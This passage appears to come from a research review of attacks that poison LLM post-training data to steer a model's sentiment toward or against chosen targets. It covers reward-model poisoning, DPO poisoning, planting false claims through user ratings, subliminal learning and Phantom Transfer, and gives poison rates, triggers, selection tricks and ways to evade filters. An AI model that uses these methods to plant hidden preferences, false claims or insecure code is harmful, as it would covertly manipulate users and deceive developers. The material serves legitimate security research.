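| HH-RLHF | Antifa, hostile | 1.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% | 55.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Coca-Cola, hostile | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| SHP | Pfizer, favourable | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| SHP | Pfizer, hostile | 9.7% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| SHP | Coca-Cola, favourable | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| SHP | Shell, hostile | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

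The results counted as successes varied widely. Ten combinations, all for favourable sentiment, ended above 93%, while hostility toward Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF barely passed the 10% threshold.

The refugee result shows how strongly the effect can compound over rounds. After SFT, favourable mentions were rare enough that a developer reading a few dozen answers could easily have missed them. Two rounds later, they appeared for most prompts. Much of this increase came from the reward model's choices. When the researchers had a clean reward model pick from the same sets of answers, it rarely picked one that mentioned the target until most of the answers did.

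These percentages probably overstate what an ordinary user would see. According to the paper's description of its main results, they count prompts for which the top-ranked answer contained the intended mention. A user normally gets a single answer, not the best of 32 picked by a poisoned reward model. This difference matters little for the 99.7% result but could matter a lot for the 11.2% one.

### Why a rare behaviour can be enough

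Baumgärtner and colleagues found two conditions that separated successful attacks from failed ones. Every attack succeeded when the language model produced the mention the attacker wanted more than 5.3% of the time after SFT, before any selection. With one exception, attacks failed when the reward model preferred the planted answer to the best original one less than 82.8% of the time.

A rate of 5.3% might be enough because the reward model selects from 32 answers to each prompt. If each answer independently has a 5.3% chance of containing the wanted mention, the chance that none of the 32 contains it is 0.947^32, or about 18%. At least one answer would therefore contain the mention for about 82% of prompts, and if the reward model always selected such an answer, the mention would appear in the same share of the next round's training data.

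The calculation is only an illustration. The paper describes the 5.3% as a share of the model's samples, but lists the same figure among its results for top-ranked answers. If it refers to top-ranked answers, mentions were rarer among individual samples, and the 82% is too high. The wanted answer also has to outscore all 31 others, which is harder than beating one good answer.

It is also doubtful that mentions occur independently, because a model may mention Shell in many of its answers about engines and in none about cake. If all the mentions fell on a tenth of the prompts, and 53% of the answers to those prompts contained one, the overall rate would still be 5.3%, but selection could yield a mention for only about 10% of prompts.

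The results for individual targets also show that neither threshold is a firm rule. In these experiments, frequent mentions after SFT were sufficient but not necessary for success. All twelve combinations above 5.3% succeeded, but so did six of the twelve at or below it. A strongly poisoned reward model was nearly always necessary, but it did not guarantee success. Only one of the four combinations in which the reward model's preference was below 82.8% succeeded, and three others failed despite a stronger preference.

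Even together, the two measures don't fully predict the outcome. Favourable mentions of refugees on HH-RLHF rose from 3.1% to 99.7%, with a reward-model preference of 95.4%. Favourable mentions of Coca-Cola on SHP had a similar starting rate (3.2%) and preference (94.0%), but reached only 6.1%. Something else about the dataset or the target must matter, and the paper does not identify it. The researchers also chose both thresholds after seeing the results of 24 runs on one pair of models, so other models would probably have different thresholds.

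Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean language model already mentions in more than 5.3% of its answers. They did not test this, since they poisoned both SFT and the reward model in every run, which is also why they suggest using separate data for the two stages.

### Does the effect survive PPO?

Baumgärtner and colleagues expected PPO to be vulnerable too, because the reward kept rising as their models trained. Later experiments with PPO had mixed results, though none measured sentiment toward a target.

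Hahm and colleagues report the strongest amplification. They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, on prompts containing a common phrase, its good answers tended to use the word "AI" and its bad answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by quality. The resulting pairs favoured answers containing the word, and so did a reward model trained on them. PPO raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. The penalty for drifting from the original model was weak (β = 0.001).

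They also tested something closer to an attack on the reward model alone, using PPO to train models without this built-in link between the word and good answers against reward models that had learned from the biased pairs. The share of answers containing the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. The models picked up the preference, but much more weakly. Both already used the word in at least a tenth of their answers, so PPO had plenty of examples to reinforce. A model would mention a little-known company less often, which would give PPO fewer examples to reinforce.

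In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) found that reinforcement learning weakened a planted preference. They wanted to detect whether a company had trained on private documents, so they planted feedback that rewarded an unusual style, such as a string of emoji, whenever a document contained a rare marker. They put this signal in 1% of the training interactions and trained with PPO or a related algorithm, GRPO. The trained models became slightly more likely to use the style when the marker appeared. On a question-answering dataset, a test based on this shift correctly identified 67% of the models that had trained on the documents and wrongly flagged 10% of those that had not.

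This result conflicts with *Best-of-Venom* less than it seems to, because the two papers measured different things. Chen and colleagues compared the strength of the reward model's preference with the change in the language model, and found that much of the preference did not carry over. *Best-of-Venom* compared the language model's behavior from one round to the next. A reward model could prefer the planted answer 95% of the time while the language model's mentions rose only from 3% to 20%, which would be weakening by the first measure and amplification by the second. Strings of emoji tied to a rare marker are also less natural than a mention of a well-known company, so the models probably produced fewer examples of them to learn from.

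The starting rate also mattered in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied an attack with a different aim from sentiment steering. Poisoning only the reward-model stage had no meaningful effect under PPO, but it worked in combination with poisoned SFT data.

### Newer models and neighbouring attacks

FLAN-T5 dates from 2022, and current chat models differ from it in size, architecture and training. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a reward model on poisoned pairs and then measured a language model's sentiment toward a chosen target. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) measures hostility toward AI after preference poisoning, but it uses DPO, which has no separate reward model.

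Hahm and colleagues again provide the nearest evidence on promoting a company. They repeated their experiment with models whose better answers promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike. The judge ranked answers for quality and had no instruction to favour the brand, but in 37% of the Tesla pairs the preferred answer promoted the company and the rejected one did not. The reverse happened in only 0.02%. Mentions of all three brands became more common as the number of answers to choose from rose from 1 to 16.

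The bias came from the model that wrote the answers. Nobody tampered with the preference labels, so this was not data poisoning in the usual sense. The researchers counted an answer as promotional if it contained the brand's name, so the results show that selection made the brands more prominent, but not how favourably the answers described them. The results still show the selection step of *Best-of-Venom* working on a newer model. They also suggest that an attacker could hide the poison by planting answers that really are better than the alternatives, because an honest annotator will mark them as better.

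Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested whether bias in preference labels reaches Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. The models had to recommend one of two jobs to a person whose name and pronouns suggested a gender. The researchers flipped some of the labels so that the stereotypical recommendation won, trained reward models on the altered labels and fine-tuned the language models on the answers the reward models selected. The more labels they flipped, the more often the language models gave stereotypical advice. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training.

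The same researchers changed a reward directly to favour conservative arguments over liberal ones, or the reverse. After a single round of selecting answers with this reward and fine-tuning on them, the opinions all three models expressed shifted in the chosen direction, including on political topics left out of training. Neither experiment shows what a small number of planted pairs could do, because the researchers flipped labels throughout the dataset with a set probability in the job experiment and controlled the reward itself in the political one.

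Other attacks on reward models have had different goals. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) poisons preference pairs to corrupt image generators. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), a dishonest training platform reverses the preference labels on examples about chosen topics, and the resulting reward models become more tolerant of hate speech. Reversing labels also lowered the reward models' accuracy on ordinary test pairs, which gives a developer a warning sign. Baumgärtner and colleagues instead added new pairs without changing the existing labels, and accuracy stayed the same.

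The largest gap is whether the attack can be made subtler. The *Best-of-Venom* poison attached mentions of the target to random prompts, so the reward model learned to favor a mention in response to any prompt. In principle an attacker could confine the poisoned pairs to questions about the target, as Yan and colleagues did with instruction data. *Best-of-Venom* did not test whether a reward model would learn such a narrow preference, or whether the language model would then limit its behavior to those questions.

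## Experiments that poison direct preference optimization and user feedback

Two experiments from 2026 used DPO and limited the poisoned preference pairs to prompts about the target, a restriction *Best-of-Venom* had not tried. They made models more hostile to some targets, but the effect was uneven. In one experiment, the models learned to rank slanted answers first but still seldom wrote them.

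### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the formula for the best possible model under RLHF, in which an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(a | x) · e^(r(x, a)/β). As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, a) = β log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. If a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

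−log σ( β log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) − β log( π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x) ) ).

The first term inside σ measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The constant β multiplies the difference between them, so with a smaller β the model has to move further from the frozen reference copy to reach the same loss.

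When training starts, the model and the reference copy are identical, so both terms are zero. Every pair, clean or poisoned, then has a loss of 0.69. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, give the gradient that drives training from there. Each step raises log π(a | x) and lowers log π(b | x), with a strength proportional to

σ( r̂(x, b) − r̂(x, a) ),

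where r̂ is the β log term for each answer. As in reward-model training, the pairs that the model gets most wrong have the largest effect.

In direct preference optimization, a poisoned pair trains the model on the difference between two answers. Suppose both answers describe a company's products in nearly the same words, but the preferred one adds a complaint about the company's ethics. Training raises the probability of the shared wording in the preferred answer and lowers it in the rejected one, so most of the effect cancels. The complaint appears only in the preferred answer, so most of the remaining effect is to make the model more likely to produce it.

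### Ranking an answer first without writing it

The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log probabilities, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely. In an invented example with β = 0.1, training lowers the log probability of the preferred, slanted answer from −100 to −110 and that of the neutral answer from −80 to −140. These are drops of 10 and 60, and multiplying the difference of 50 by β gives 5. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.007, and the model now ranks the slanted answer first, but it is about 22,000 times less likely to write that exact answer than before training.

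*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. It is harmless to the developer's aim if the lost probability moves to answers that mean much the same as the preferred one, and "catastrophic" if it moves to answers with the opposite meaning. An attacker can't be sure where the probability will go either, and the attack would fail if it went to neutral answers instead of other hostile ones.

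*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell sharply after DPO, on test data as well as training data. It attributes this partly to pairs whose two answers are similar in meaning. Poisoned pairs for sentiment steering often have this similarity, because the attacker wants the two answers to differ mainly in slant.

A lower loss does not guarantee better results in generated text either. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) compares the DPO loss with the win rate, how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a baseline model. In the paper's examples, some models have a lower loss than others but also a lower win rate.

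DPO also lacks the feedback loop that strengthened the planted behaviour in *Best-of-Venom*. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it learns from a fixed set of answers, not from new ones the model writes during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how well a DPO-trained model generalizes beyond its training data compared with one trained through an explicit reward model.

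### Planting hostility toward AI

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* most clearly measures the gap between ranking and writing. It mainly studies attackers who offer training data that raises a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use it. Most of its experiments poison SFT data, but an appendix tests DPO.

The poisoned data was meant to make the model criticize AI whenever a prompt concerned it, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer criticized AI, while the rejected one gave similar information without the criticism. These pairs made up 10% of the preference data, and the rest came from HH-RLHF. The researchers trained public SFT versions of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B for one pass over the data.

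| Measure | Pythia-2.8B, before | Pythia-2.8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs in which the model gives the hostile answer the higher probability | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI that get a hostile answer | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

The ranking test was stricter than the DPO loss. The loss can fall while the neutral answer remains more likely, as long as the hostile answer's likelihood relative to the neutral one rises above its level in the reference copy. The hostile answer became the more likely of the two in almost every pair, yet Qwen2.5-7B wrote hostile answers to only 7% of new prompts.

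The researchers suggest that DPO's relative objective may explain the low success rates. Likelihood displacement would be consistent with this, but they did not report whether the hostile answers became more or less likely in absolute terms. The ranking figures also come from pairs the models had trained on, whereas the success rates come from new prompts, so some of the gap could be memorization. The models may have learned the preference for those pairs without extending it to other questions about AI. Testing the ranking on new pairs would separate the two explanations.

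A developer would have had little reason to reject the data. On a test of helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against the preferred answers in HH-RLHF rose from 58.2% to 76.5%, and Pythia-2.8B's from 39.4% to 40.4%. Most of this gain may come from the clean pairs, since the baselines are the models before DPO, not models trained on clean pairs alone.

### Planting hostility toward Biden, OpenAI and abortion

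Das and colleagues also used DPO on the three targets from their SFT experiments. For each prompt about a target, the preferred answer was slanted and the rejected answer was the model's usual one. Llama 2 7B Chat generated both answers and was also the model being trained. The poison rates are again shares of all training examples.

The table lists the mean negativity score from the judge model and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The clean model scored 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on MMLU.

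| Target and measure | 5% poisoned | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negativity | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Joe Biden, MMLU | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI, negativity | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI, MMLU | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Abortion, negativity | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Abortion, MMLU | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The score of 0.61 for Biden is the highest in the study for any model without a defence, and it came from the lowest poison rate. It is weak evidence that a little poison works better than a lot, because training had badly damaged the model. It scored 0.21 on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give about 0.25. The damage may also have affected the negativity score, because the judge rated the tone of the text and not whether it made a coherent case against Biden. The Biden models at 33% and 100% also scored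 at or below the level of guessing on MMLU. Only the 50% model kept most of its ability, and its negativity score was 0.32.

The training settings may have contributed to the damage. Das and colleagues set β to 0.01, a tenth of the value Pathmanathan and colleagues used in most of their experiments. The lower value let the model drift much further from the reference copy.

A second version of the attack gives more credible evidence. Its preferred answer was the model's usual answer followed by the slanted one, and its rejected answer was the usual one alone. The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so the shared opening cancels from the DPO loss. The loss then depends only on whether the model ends the answer there or continues with the slanted part. MMLU accuracy stayed between 0.40 and 0.44 in all twelve of these models. Negativity ranged from 0.22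 to 0.37 for Biden, from 0.19 to 0.36 for OpenAI and from 0.13 to 0.20 for abortion.

DPO can therefore make a model more negative about a named target without ruining the model, although the effect on abortion was small. At 5% poisoning, the models scored 0.22 for Biden, 0.19 for OpenAI and 0.13 for abortion, which was the same as the abortion score without poisoning. The scores also didn't rise steadily with the poison rate.

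Das and colleagues did not succeed in making models more favourable to a target. They trained 24 models for this purpose across both versions, and none scored more than 0.02 below the clean model's 0.13. Sixteen were more negative than the clean model, though often by only 0.01 or 0.02. The largest increase was for Biden, where a model trained on 50% favourable examples scored 0.22. Das and colleagues suspect that the model's usual answers were already so positive that the two answers in each pair hardly differed.

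### Earlier attacks with code words

DPO can make a model write planted content reliably when the task is simpler. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tried to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with the question "What do you think?" They poisoned 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF by working the name into the preferred answer, and left the SFT data clean. Their measure of success was the increase in how often the name appeared, compared with a clean model. These four of their 22 models show the range, in percentage points:

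| Model | Tesla | Starbucks | Trump | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 22.5 | 47.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 64.8 | 97.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |

The experiment on hostility toward AI adapted this training procedure, but Qwen2.5-7B rarely criticized AI. The relative loss alone can't explain this, because Qwen1.5 14B was also trained with a relative loss and mentioned Starbucks in nearly every answer, despite less than a third of the poison rate in the AI experiment. Inserting a name after a fixed question is probably easier to learn than taking a stance whenever a subject comes up, and the large differences between models in the table show that the choice of model also matters.

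The wording of the trigger also made a large difference. In Llama 3 8B, the everyday question raised mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points, while the out-of-place phrase "energy saving mode" raised them by 93.6. An implicit trigger consists of ordinary language about the target, so results for conspicuous phrases are a poor guide to how well one would work. Fu and colleagues counted mentions without rating their tone, so their figures show that an attacker can make a model mention a company but not whether the model will speak well or badly of it.

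Pathmanathan and colleagues' 2024 study is known for a much lower poison rate, but it planted harmful output rather than sentiment. They used 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness and reversed the labels on some of them, so that the more harmful answer was marked as preferred. In the code-word version, they also added a trigger to the end of each poisoned prompt.

Their main contribution was a way to choose which pairs to reverse. They trained a model on the clean data, then picked the pairs in which it most strongly favoured the harmless answer. Reversing the labels on those pairs contradicts what a clean model would learn as sharply as possible, which gives the pairs a large weight in the gradient. On Llama 2 7B, reversing 0.5% of the pairs (about 212) in this way gave a harmfulness rating from GPT-4 of 3.42 out of 5 after five passes over the data, almost the same as the 3.43 from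 reversing 4% at random.

The match was weaker on other models. Pathmanathan and colleagues also scored the attacks by how much a clean reward model's ratings differed with and without the trigger. On Gemma 7B, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, carefully chosen, scored 2.49 after five passes, compared with 5.25 for poisoning 4% at random. On Mistral 7B, the scores were 1.62 and 3.01. The method also requires access to the training data and to a model much like the victim's. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with those for the other two models.

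Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poison. Reversing a selected 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random, and Pathmanathan and colleagues call even the lower rate impractical. Neither the 0.5% nor the 25% figure transfers directly to sentiment steering. Their attack without a trigger tried to make the model more harmful on all prompts, while sentiment steering aims to change the model only on prompts about a subject such as Joe Biden.

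### Poisoning through users' ratings

All of these attackers could change the preference data directly, by writing answers or reversing labels. An ordinary chatbot user can only write prompts and rate the responses, but developers sometimes train later versions of a model on those ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts and ratings are enough to plant a false claim.

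The user first has to get the model to produce the claim. Hillel and colleagues asked the model to choose at random between an accurate statement and a false one, then gave the false one a positive rating whenever it appeared. Models mostly complied with the request. GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B-beta 68%. The researchers then built training sets that simulated such ratings, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr-7B-beta on the result.

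Most of the experiments used KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad and so needs no pairs. With 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned, the researchers planted three kinds of behaviour:

- **A fictional animal.** The model learned that a "wag" lives in the African jungle. It chose this claim on 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and on 51 to 65% afterwards.
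- **False financial news.** One invented story had Apple cancelling production of the iPhone 17. Choices of the false story rose from 34% to 80.7%.
- **Insecure code.** The model learned to switch off a security check when connecting to a website. It did so in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding requests.

The multiple-choice results overstate what users would see. When the researchers asked open questions such as "What is a wag?", the models trained on 1,000 to 5,000 examples gave their original answers about the animal and the news. Even with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, only 16% of open answers contained the planted claim. When Hillel and colleagues instead wrote the false claims directly into the training examples, 10% poisoning produced them in 93% of open answers.

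DPO gave weaker results again. Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment on the fictional animal with 2,000 pairs, 10% of them poisoned, and report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers. They don't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model, which already chose the false claim 5% of the time. They call the effect comparable to KTO's, but it is far below 51 to 65%. The result does support their narrower point that the route isn't limited to one training method.

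None of these tests measured sentiment. The story about Apple would damage the company if people believed it, but the researchers checked only whether the model repeated the claim, not whether it spoke less favourably of Apple in general. The coding result may be more relevant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact. Any chat model can already criticize a company, so a group of users who consistently rewarded criticism of one company might have more success than those who promoted the wag.

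## Experiments with training data that never mention the target

Almost all the poisoned examples described so far mention the target, so someone who reads enough of the training data can find them. Since 2025, researchers have shown that a model can pick up a preference for something its training examples never mention. They first showed this for animals, using number sequences as training data, and later for political leaders, a country and a religion.

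### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They used two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. They gave the teacher a system prompt to love a certain animal, such as the owl, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then discarded any output that contained something other than numbers and trained the student on the rest with SFT. The student's fine-tuning data included neither the system prompt nor the word "owl", but the student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

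Replications show that the effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 sequences from a teacher model told to love wolves, and the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used 25,800 sequences from a teacher told to love cats. The student named the cat in 87% of answers when they trained it with the smallest LoRA adapter, but in only 3% when they fine-tuned all of its weights on the same sequences.

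Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning and was strongest with medium-sized adapters. Feng and colleagues traced the advantage of medium-sized adapters to the use of one learning rate for every adapter size. When they tuned the rate for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the preference best. Full fine-tuning also transferred it strongly once the student had 500,000 sequences, so the effect doesn't require LoRA. But it depends on choices that the developer makes and an outside attacker usually can't control, including the system prompt. When Nief and colleagues left out the system prompt used in training, their student named the wolf in only 12.9% of answers.

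The preference can pass to the student partly through how often the teacher uses each number at the start of a sequence. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only those frequencies. In three small Pythia models, students trained on the replacements kept 40 to 92% of the transfer. In four OLMo models they kept only 5 to 36%, so most of the transfer there must depend on something else, such as the order of the numbers.

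Subliminal learning mostly fails when the teacher and the student are different models. Draganov and colleagues found almost no transfer when they trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o. Feng and colleagues found a faint effect between different models with far more data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on a million number sequences that Qwen had written under a prompt to love cats. Qwen named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, and Llama did so in a few percent. An attacker relying on number sequences would therefore need to know which model the developer will train and have access to it.

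### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues got around this limit with Phantom Transfer, an attack published in February 2026 that uses ordinary text instead of numbers. They used a system prompt to make a teacher model, either Gemma 3 12B or GPT-4.1, favour the target, and had it give short answers to the general instructions in the Alpaca dataset. They then removed answers that referred to the target, first by keyword and then with a judge model that had been told what the target was.

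The remaining examples look like a terse assistant wrote them. In the dataset meant to promote the United Kingdom, the answer to a request to explain an API is "A software intermediary." To train clean models for comparison, the researchers made a second dataset in the same way but without the system prompt.

The four main targets were Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom, and the main student models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B. Nearly every combination of teacher, student and target worked, while the clean models stayed near zero. One exception was GPT-4.1 as a teacher for Stalin. Draganov and colleagues suggest it may have refused to adopt an admiring attitude toward him.

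The researchers later tested three more student models on Reagan and Catholicism. The table shows how often models trained on Gemma 3's answers named the target as their favourite. The figures for the two GPT models come from runs where the researchers had removed a random tenth of the examples, as a baseline for judging filters.

| Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
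| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 74% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 12% | 96% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38% | 6% | not tested | not tested |

Among the three added students, success ranged from 6% to 96%. Qwen3 was the easiest of the three to steer toward Reagan but the hardest to steer toward Catholicism. An attacker who had tested the data on one model could not reliably predict the result on another.

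These figures come from conditions that favour the attacker, since every SFT example in the main datasets was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. The attack therefore suits someone who supplies a whole dataset better than someone who can add a few examples to another person's.

Draganov and colleagues also trained the open models with small LoRA adapters, which seem to make the attack more effective. When Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on the released Catholicism data, the model named Catholicism in 54% of answers with an adapter of the same size and in 14% with full fine-tuning.

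All the datasets promoted their targets, so the results don't show whether the method could make a model hostile to one. The main measure was the set of "name your favourite" questions, which don't test for a slant in longer answers.

### Shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues explained subliminal learning by the fact that the teacher and the student start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument shows why unrelated data can be enough. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change d. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A small training step that moves the student's output toward the teacher's changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of

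JᵀJd.

The inner product of JᵀJd with d is |Jd|², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, and it usually moves partly in the same direction. If the student starts from different weights, its J is a different matrix and this guarantee no longer holds.

Strictly, the argument covers only a teacher whose weights have changed. In most of the experiments above, the teacher got its preference from a system prompt and kept its original weights, so the argument applies to those experiments by analogy at best. It fits better with the number-sequence experiments of Tang and colleagues, who fine-tuned their teachers to prefer an animal. It also fits better with another experiment by Cloud and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues repeated, where a small teacher network learned to recognize handwritten digits. A student with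 the same initial weights then trained on images of random noise to match only three of the teacher's outputs, which had no role in naming digits. The student still learned to recognize digits.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student models need to have in common. They paired teachers and students that differed in their random weights before pre-training, their pre-training data, or both. Each student trained on number sequences, and the researchers then measured the probability it gave to the teacher's favourite animal. The table shows the share of runs in which that probability was higher than in every comparison run without a biased teacher, and the median increase in those runs.

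| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
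| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Using the same finished model had by far the largest effect. Sharing only the initial weights helped in Pythia but gave no clear advantage in OLMo. Some transfer remained after every change, so shared weights strengthen subliminal learning but aren't necessary for it.

They can't explain Phantom Transfer, in which training on Gemma 3's answers shifted the sentiment of GPT-4.1, OLMo 2, Llama and Qwen. Of the three added student models, Gemma 4 is the most closely related to the teacher, Gemma 3, yet the data targeting Reagan affected it the least.

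### Associations that all models learn

Draganov and colleagues propose that models of different families learn similar associations from similar pre-training text. Certain words and framings are associated with Catholicism or Britain in much of what people write. A teacher model told to favour the target may use these words and framings even in answers about other subjects, and another model trained on those answers could pick up the same association.

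The datasets contain such traces. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post about the attack, concedes that the attack "isn't strictly subliminal". The answers meant to promote Stalin often contained the phrase "forging ahead", and a dataset for New York City included public transport as a recommended remedy for climate change.

Feng and colleagues looked for words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment" in the data about Catholicism and found them in about one of every 200 examples. They then rebuilt the dataset with a different judge model, which rejected such examples much more often. With the smallest adapter, students trained on the new version named Catholicism about half as often. This was a single run, but it suggests that faint references cause a good part of the effect. Feng and colleagues report that Conmy and, separately, Casademunt and colleagues also attribute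 the transfer between models to subtle cues in meaning.

How open-ended the instructions are also matters. Draganov and colleagues had a judge model rate how many different answers each instruction allowed, then trained Gemma 3 on 5,000 poisoned answers about a single target, Catholicism. The model named Catholicism in more than 50% of its answers with the most open-ended instructions, such as a request for a metaphor, and in less than 20% with moderately open-ended ones. Shared associations would explain this well, because a teacher writing a metaphor can choose among many images, while one asked for the probability of rolling a four can only answer "1/6".

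Poisoned answers to open-ended instructions worked better when the rest of the dataset consisted of poisoned answers to narrow questions than when it consisted of clean answers. Hints in the answers don't easily explain this result, because it is hard to see how "1/6" or "Lewis Carroll" could hint at Catholicism. A reader of *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the researchers' second post, suggested a simpler explanation in which the narrow answers carry no signal, and replacing clean answers with them helps only because clean answers pull the model back toward its usual behaviour. Nobody has reported a test that separates the two explanations.

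Draganov and colleagues say in the same post that they don't know which features of the poisoned data cause the effect. The attack still worked after suspicious examples were removed and another model reworded every answer, so the cause doesn't lie only in the most suggestive examples or only in exact word choices. The best available explanation for why the effect crosses model families is that many models share the same associations.

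### Small correlations that add up

A theory called log-linearity explains how many faint signals could have a large effect together. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an approximation. Let s be a system prompt, p a user's prompt and r a response. Then

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s),

where ψ(p, r) and φ(s) are vectors with roughly 10,000 entries. The vector φ(s) represents what the system prompt does to the model, and ψ(p, r) represents the example.

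Write φ(∅) for the vector when there is no system prompt, and let v = φ(s) − φ(∅). Then

log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · v.

If s is an instruction to love owls, a positive value means s makes this response more likely. The value is large for "I love owls." It is close to zero for most text, but rarely exactly zero.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training responses when no system prompt is present. If it does this mainly by moving φ(∅), then φ(∅) moves along the sum of the examples' ψ vectors. Thousands of examples that each point very slightly along v can together move the model far in that direction. The model then behaves much as it would with the instruction in its prompt.

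A teacher's output tends to point in the direction of v because the difference between the two log probabilities, averaged over everything the teacher might write under s, is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Filtering out references to the target removes the examples with the largest differences but can leave many with small ones. Clean examples contribute little in the direction of v, which fits the finding that diluting the data weakens the attack.

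Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the theory on existing preference datasets, with no text written by a teacher model. They selected pairs in which a system prompt would have strengthened the preference for the winning answer. Models trained on these pairs acquired the behaviour the system prompt described. In one case, a model answered in Spanish although the original dataset contained no Spanish. The selected pairs also worked on models from other families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that DPO on pairs chosen this way strengthens the intended trait more than DPO on randomly chosen pairs.

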